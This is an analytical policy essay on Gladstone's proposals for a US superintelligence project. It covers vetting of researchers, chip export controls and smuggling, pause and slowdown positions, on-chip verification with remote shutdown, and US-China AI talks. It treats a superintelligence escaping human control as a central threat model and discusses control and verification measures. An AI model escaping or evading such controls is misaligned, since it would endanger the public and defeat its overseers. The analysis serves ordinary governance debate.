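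The brothers propose detailed checks on family and travel, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. They want the process to be faster and more thorough than the government's ordinary security clearance, and to make it easier for cleared foreigners to join. An executive order would also protect labs from wrongful-termination lawsuits when they dismiss people who fail the checks.

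One objection is that this would treat people as suspects because of their ancestry and drive away researchers the United States needs. An earlier program, the Justice Department's China Initiative against economic espionage, began in 2018 and ended in 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias.

Even an accurate screening process would flag many innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 1,000 researchers with ties to China are working for its government, and that the checks catch 80% of spies and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. The checks would flag 4 spies and about 50 innocent people. The lawsuit protection would remove one of the few remedies those 50 had. Some might take their knowledge to a Chinese lab, which is what the policy aims to prevent.

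Harris and Harris acknowledge many of the drawbacks of vetting. They call Chinese researchers "invaluable to American tech", expect constitutional obstacles, and say that vetting forces a direct trade-off between security and technical talent. They also warn that security rules could do as much damage as theft if they slow American research too much. They say less about whether vetting is fair to the people who fail it.

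It would be fairer to check everyone with sensitive access, regardless of ethnicity, for debts, threatened relatives and other sources of pressure. The burden would still fall most heavily on people with family in China. Arnold would require federal vetting only for work on high-risk models, which would at least keep the number of people affected small.

### Closing the gaps in chip controls

The United States blocks many chip sales by listing foreign organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. Harris and Harris argue that this fails because a new subsidiary or shell company is not on the list. In one case, a bridge carried silicon wafers between two factories of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, only one of which was on the list.

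Exemptions also create gaps in chip controls. A January 2025 rule capped some countries at 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. A country could have imported almost 51,000 chips through thirty orders of 1,699 without using any of its quota.

Gladstone would replace the blacklist with a list of approved buyers, which would exclude new shell companies that a blacklist misses. Honest new companies would also have to wait, and an approved buyer could still resell its chips or rent them out. The brothers also want to ban broader classes of hardware, because Chinese engineers have built large training systems from older and mixed chips, and officials cannot foresee every way around a narrow technical limit. A broader ban would block more harmless uses, and American companies would lose more sales.

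The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, fit Gladstone's argument well. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts the reported history. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a newly created Singapore firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

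Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire complained that Huang gave no figure for how many chips reached China, which is what senators most needed to know.

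Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson. On those figures, China gets about nine times as many chips through smuggling and remote access as it makes. Mahmood cites another estimate, that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much computing power as Google. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless Chinese companies rent a great deal of capacity abroad or the ownership estimate misses many smuggled chips. If Sullivan is even roughly right, better enforcement would matter more than banning more kinds of chip.

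A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned ones. Factories also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is unrestricted if its designer is not "approved" or "authorized". These designations are close to Gladstone's approved list. The rule also removed the export-control category for model weights, which was part of a 2025 regulation that the government had already stopped enforcing.

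### Would selling chips to China be safer?

While closing these gaps, Washington also allowed some sales. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's newest. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026), officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

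By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had since stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. The stockpile figure deserves some caution, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

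Critics say export controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry by giving it a protected market. Huang similarly argues that the United States benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology. Some evidence supports the critics' objection. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market by August, when some H200s were reaching China under case-by-case import licences.

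Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese factories still make far too few chips. Harris and Harris cite the chief executive of DeepSeek, who named American controls as the main limit on China's progress. Beijing also restricted the H200 after Washington offered it, so selling China more chips would probably not persuade it to give up on its own chip industry now, even if earlier controls helped start the push to build one.

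Controls on chipmaking machines could slow that industry directly. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 Congress will pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of an important class of machines made by the Dutch company ASML. He also expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it comes within a few years, China's chip factories will probably not have time to catch up. If it takes 15 years, China may by then make all the advanced chips it needs, and the United States will have lost chip sales to China and its leverage over the country.

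## How does Gladstone's position compare with calls to pause or slow AI?

Gladstone shares its central fear, loss of control, with people who want to stop building more capable AI altogether. They disagree mainly about China. Gladstone thinks the United States has to slow China down because no agreement with Beijing would currently hold, while pause campaigners think an agreement is the only safe option. Many people at AI labs want something in between.

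### What the other groups want

Pause advocates campaign to halt or ban the development of more capable AI until developers can show that it is safe, while safety-first advocates argue that development may continue, but only as fast as tests, safeguards and oversight allow.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the treaty. The proposal sets its threshold at roughly the level of GPT-4, and one of its tests is 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The prohibited tier in Gladstone's 2024 illustration also started at 10²⁵ operations.

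The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has worried about loss of control for about two decades. In November 2025 its researchers drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition banning both research towards superintelligence and training runs above 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using today's safe applications. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also considered a US national project of the kind Gladstone studied and judged its risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

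The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It leaves out chips, enforcement and China, which probably helped it attract people as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

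Lab insiders have asked for less. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown now.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), a news report. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

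| Position | What would stop | Who would slow down | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Training beyond roughly GPT-4 | Everyone | An international agency |
| MIRI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Everyone | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Everyone | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Whoever governments later agreed on | An international effort, still to be built |
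| Amodei | Training runs that look too risky | Frontier labs | The US government |
| Gladstone, 2025 | The project's own work, if security, control or oversight fails | China first | The project's leaders and US security agencies |

### Common ground

Gladstone's 2024 plan included a legal limit on compute, which made it closer to PauseAI's position than to most positions in Washington. By 2025 the firm had more in common with Amodei. Gladstone and Amodei both want conditions for a halt, and both want the government to learn about problems without relying on lab executives. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Jeremie Harris said he was "quite sympathetic" to Amodei's earlier argument that the United States should use its lead over China to extend that lead.

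Harris and Harris also want the government to pay for much of the research on controlling AI, because investors have little reason to. They think labs mostly use current control techniques to protect their brands, for example by stopping models from making controversial statements, and that these techniques won't work on a superintelligence.

Pause campaigners should also want much of the security that Gladstone recommends. A lab that stops training still has its model weights, and a thief could continue training them.

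Labenz, the host, instead read the 2025 report as a warning against a national project. Such a project would require the United States to fix a huge number of weaknesses, compromise some of its core values and concentrate a great deal of power. He thought that was reason enough to try rebuilding trust with China instead, however poor the odds, and said people have far more in common with the Chinese than with AI systems.

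The brothers were amused, because other readers had asked them why they were telling people to build superintelligence. Edouard Harris called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". He said they began unsure whether a national project was a good idea, and concluded that most of their measures were necessary either way, because China could rob or sabotage five private projects as easily as one public one.

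This is a good answer about locks, supply chains and vetting, but it does not address Labenz's main objection, which is to the race itself. A country could secure every lab and still decide neither to build superintelligence nor to sabotage anyone else's.

### Who should slow down?

Jake Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months. If he is right and China keeps going at full speed while the US waits, Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would use up half of that lead, and two such waits would use up all of it. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to copy in the meantime.

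Gladstone would delay China's AI development to give the US time for such waits. PauseAI and MIRI would bind both countries to stop, so that neither fell behind the other by stopping.

Like Gladstone, MIRI accepts coercion. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. But MIRI would use coercion to enforce a rule that also bound the United States. China might find that easier to accept than a campaign to keep it behind, though it might also suspect that a freeze imposed while America is ahead would have the same effect.

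Gladstone comes closest to the pause camp in its hope that better intelligence on China would let the United States choose not to build superintelligence. American spies would, in effect, do the job of treaty inspectors. As long as they reported that China was not close to superintelligence, the United States could hold back without any promise from China.

### Why Gladstone rules out a deal

The national security professionals the brothers interviewed dismissed cooperation with China or Russia. The 2025 report gives two examples of why trust is lacking. Russia systematically violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty from the mid-2000s. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, refuses to discuss this with diplomats, and is building an underground command complex that could hold ten Pentagons.

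The treaty example is about Russia, and China never signed that treaty. Washington and Moscow destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it while inspecting each other's sites. Those inspections ended in 2001, a few years before the violations the brothers describe. The episode is good evidence that an agreement needs continuing verification, but weak evidence that rivals cannot make one.

China's nuclear secrecy shows that it hides military programmes, not that it breaks promises. A better example for Gladstone would be Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge to Barack Obama that China would not hack companies for commercial gain. Hacking seemed to fall at first, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, which had no inspection system.

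The opinions of national security professionals deserve some weight because many of them have dealt with China directly. But their job is to prepare for bad faith, and the brothers do not report consulting arms-control negotiators or Chinese officials.

### What could the two countries verify?

On-chip verification means tamper-resistant hardware that would let one country check how another uses its AI chips. In the version Jeremie Harris described, a sealed enclosure would resist tampering or at least reveal it to inspectors. A small extra chip inside would check the main chip's inputs and outputs. Harris and Harris would also like the hardware to allow remote shutdown.

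Edouard Harris thought the idea was worth "a few billion bucks", even though it seemed unlikely to succeed. His contacts doubted that any enclosure could keep out a state with full control of the chip and plenty of time. But a cheater would have to break into something like a million chips to gain much computing power. Jeremie worried most about time, because chips are slow to design, manufacture and debug.

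The brothers want the national superintelligence project to help develop this hardware, using its own AI to speed up the design. That might be the fastest way, but the tools for an agreement could then arrive at about the same time as the system the agreement was supposed to prevent.

MIRI's researchers would start with cruder methods, such as tracking where the chips are and checking how their owners use them. One of Gladstone's findings supports this approach. Everyone the brothers asked, from intelligence officers to hardware experts, agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence data centre because it would use so much energy. Intelligence specialists added that spreading the work across several states would leave the communication links too vulnerable. If China faces the same limits, each country could probably tell whether the other was building a new giant site.

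It is much harder to know what an existing site is doing, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look from outside like one answering customers' questions. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with smaller sites, and MIRI's researchers concede that this could make their agreement less effective. This is an argument against waiting for tamper-proof chips, because by the time they are ready, the data centres that matter may be smaller and easier to hide.

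### Is a shared danger enough?

Pause advocates reply that a deal does not depend on China's goodwill. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone, so Chinese leaders would have a selfish reason to stop.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when this works. In it, a government values winning the race with a controlled superintelligence at +100, losing the race at −100 and a joint halt at 0. Loss of control is worth −1,000 to both countries, whichever one causes it, and happens with probability *p*.

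- If China halts, the United States can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* from continuing alone. This is negative once *p* is above about 9%, so the United States does better to halt as well.
- If China continues and each side has an even chance of winning, the United States can expect −1,000*p* from racing and −100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* from halting. Racing is better.

The estimates that Harris and Harris call typical range from 10% to 80%, all above 9%. At those levels, both countries would prefer a joint halt, but each would stop only if confident that the other had stopped. This supports the pause camp's view that both countries have a motive to stop, as well as Gladstone's emphasis on verification.

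The second result assumes that competition does not make loss of control more likely, but Labenz thinks it does. If *p* is 20% when one country races, it only has to exceed 28% when two do for the United States to do better by halting alone.

The model also assumes that both governments believe the danger is real, but their public statements suggest otherwise. Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering" (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). After Amodei again called for a slowdown, audits and international guardrails, Trump called AI safety concerns a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*).

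Chinese opinion on AI risk may be changing. Days before Trump and Xi met in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and the heads of some Chinese labs talk openly about getting AI to improve itself.

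### Does talk of a race make agreement harder?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in 2018 that race language is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it spreads fear, discourages cooperation and gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety. If they are right, Gladstone's report may help to create the distrust it describes, since it presents superintelligence as a decisive weapon and calls for attacks on China's progress.

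People in AI policy once urged the Harrises not to use the term AGI with US officials. Edouard said he could sympathise, since nobody can take such an idea back once it has spread, but the brothers thought someone would have published a manifesto sooner or later. Jeremie thought that staying silent only wasted the chance to inform officials before the subject became politicised. Edouard added that Chinese translations of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* were circulating in China soon after its publication.

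That last fact also helps the critics, because it means Chinese readers see what Americans write about beating them. Some of Gladstone's evidence for a race helps the critics too. China announced AI investment worth about $275 billion, adjusted for local prices, within days of the launch of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The brothers say this could be the first decisive step in a national superintelligence strategy. It could also have been a response to the Americans, although officials can't have planned all of it in a few days.

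In the interview, Labenz suggested that if Altman publicly turned against the race, others might follow. Edouard thought one defection would not be enough unless it came with frightening results from a new model. Jeremie expected an American administration to worry about China and race harder. His prediction was partly tested in September 2026, when Altman supported a slowdown but did not stop building. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", which fits the prediction, but within two weeks the American and Chinese governments had also agreed to hold talks on AI risks.

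### Two races

Mark Beall, who co-wrote Gladstone's 2024 plan and then left the firm, took a different position on China in June 2025. He told a House committee that the United States was in two AI races. The first is for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to dominate it through deregulation, faster military adoption and sales of American AI abroad. He said the second, towards superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived", and described it as humanity racing against time and its own creation.

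Beall suggested that the second race might need a treaty, and asked Congress to be open to a narrow dialogue with China. With suitable verification, he said, "maybe there could be a deal". The Harrises also want verification, but unlike Beall, who would start talking first, they argue that China must do much more to earn America's trust before there is any chance of cooperation.

Beall's distinction lets a politician be tough on China and still support a treaty. In practice the two races are hard to separate, because the same companies run both on the same chips. Deregulation that helps an American lab sell more AI also brings in money for its work on superintelligence. Beall's plan would therefore need to specify clearly where commercial competition has to stop, and his short statement to the committee did not do so.

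### What the 2026 talks achieved

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced roughly the dialogue Beall had asked for. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

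The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not mean the governments are negotiating over superintelligence in Gladstone's sense. They announced no training limits or inspections. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), although the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

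The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

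Gladstone's case against a deal dates from the spring of 2025, before any of these talks. The brothers argued mainly that one side could secretly break its promises at the other's expense, and neither government has made such a promise about superintelligence. An incident channel requires very little trust, because a country gives up nothing by using it. If the brothers also meant that the two countries could agree on nothing about AI, the talks have proved them wrong.

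The Shenzhen meeting also gives some reason to doubt that China is the main obstacle. Trump said there that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Harrises would probably not take Xi at his word. Washington could learn more by proposing a specific limit with inspections and seeing whether Beijing accepted.
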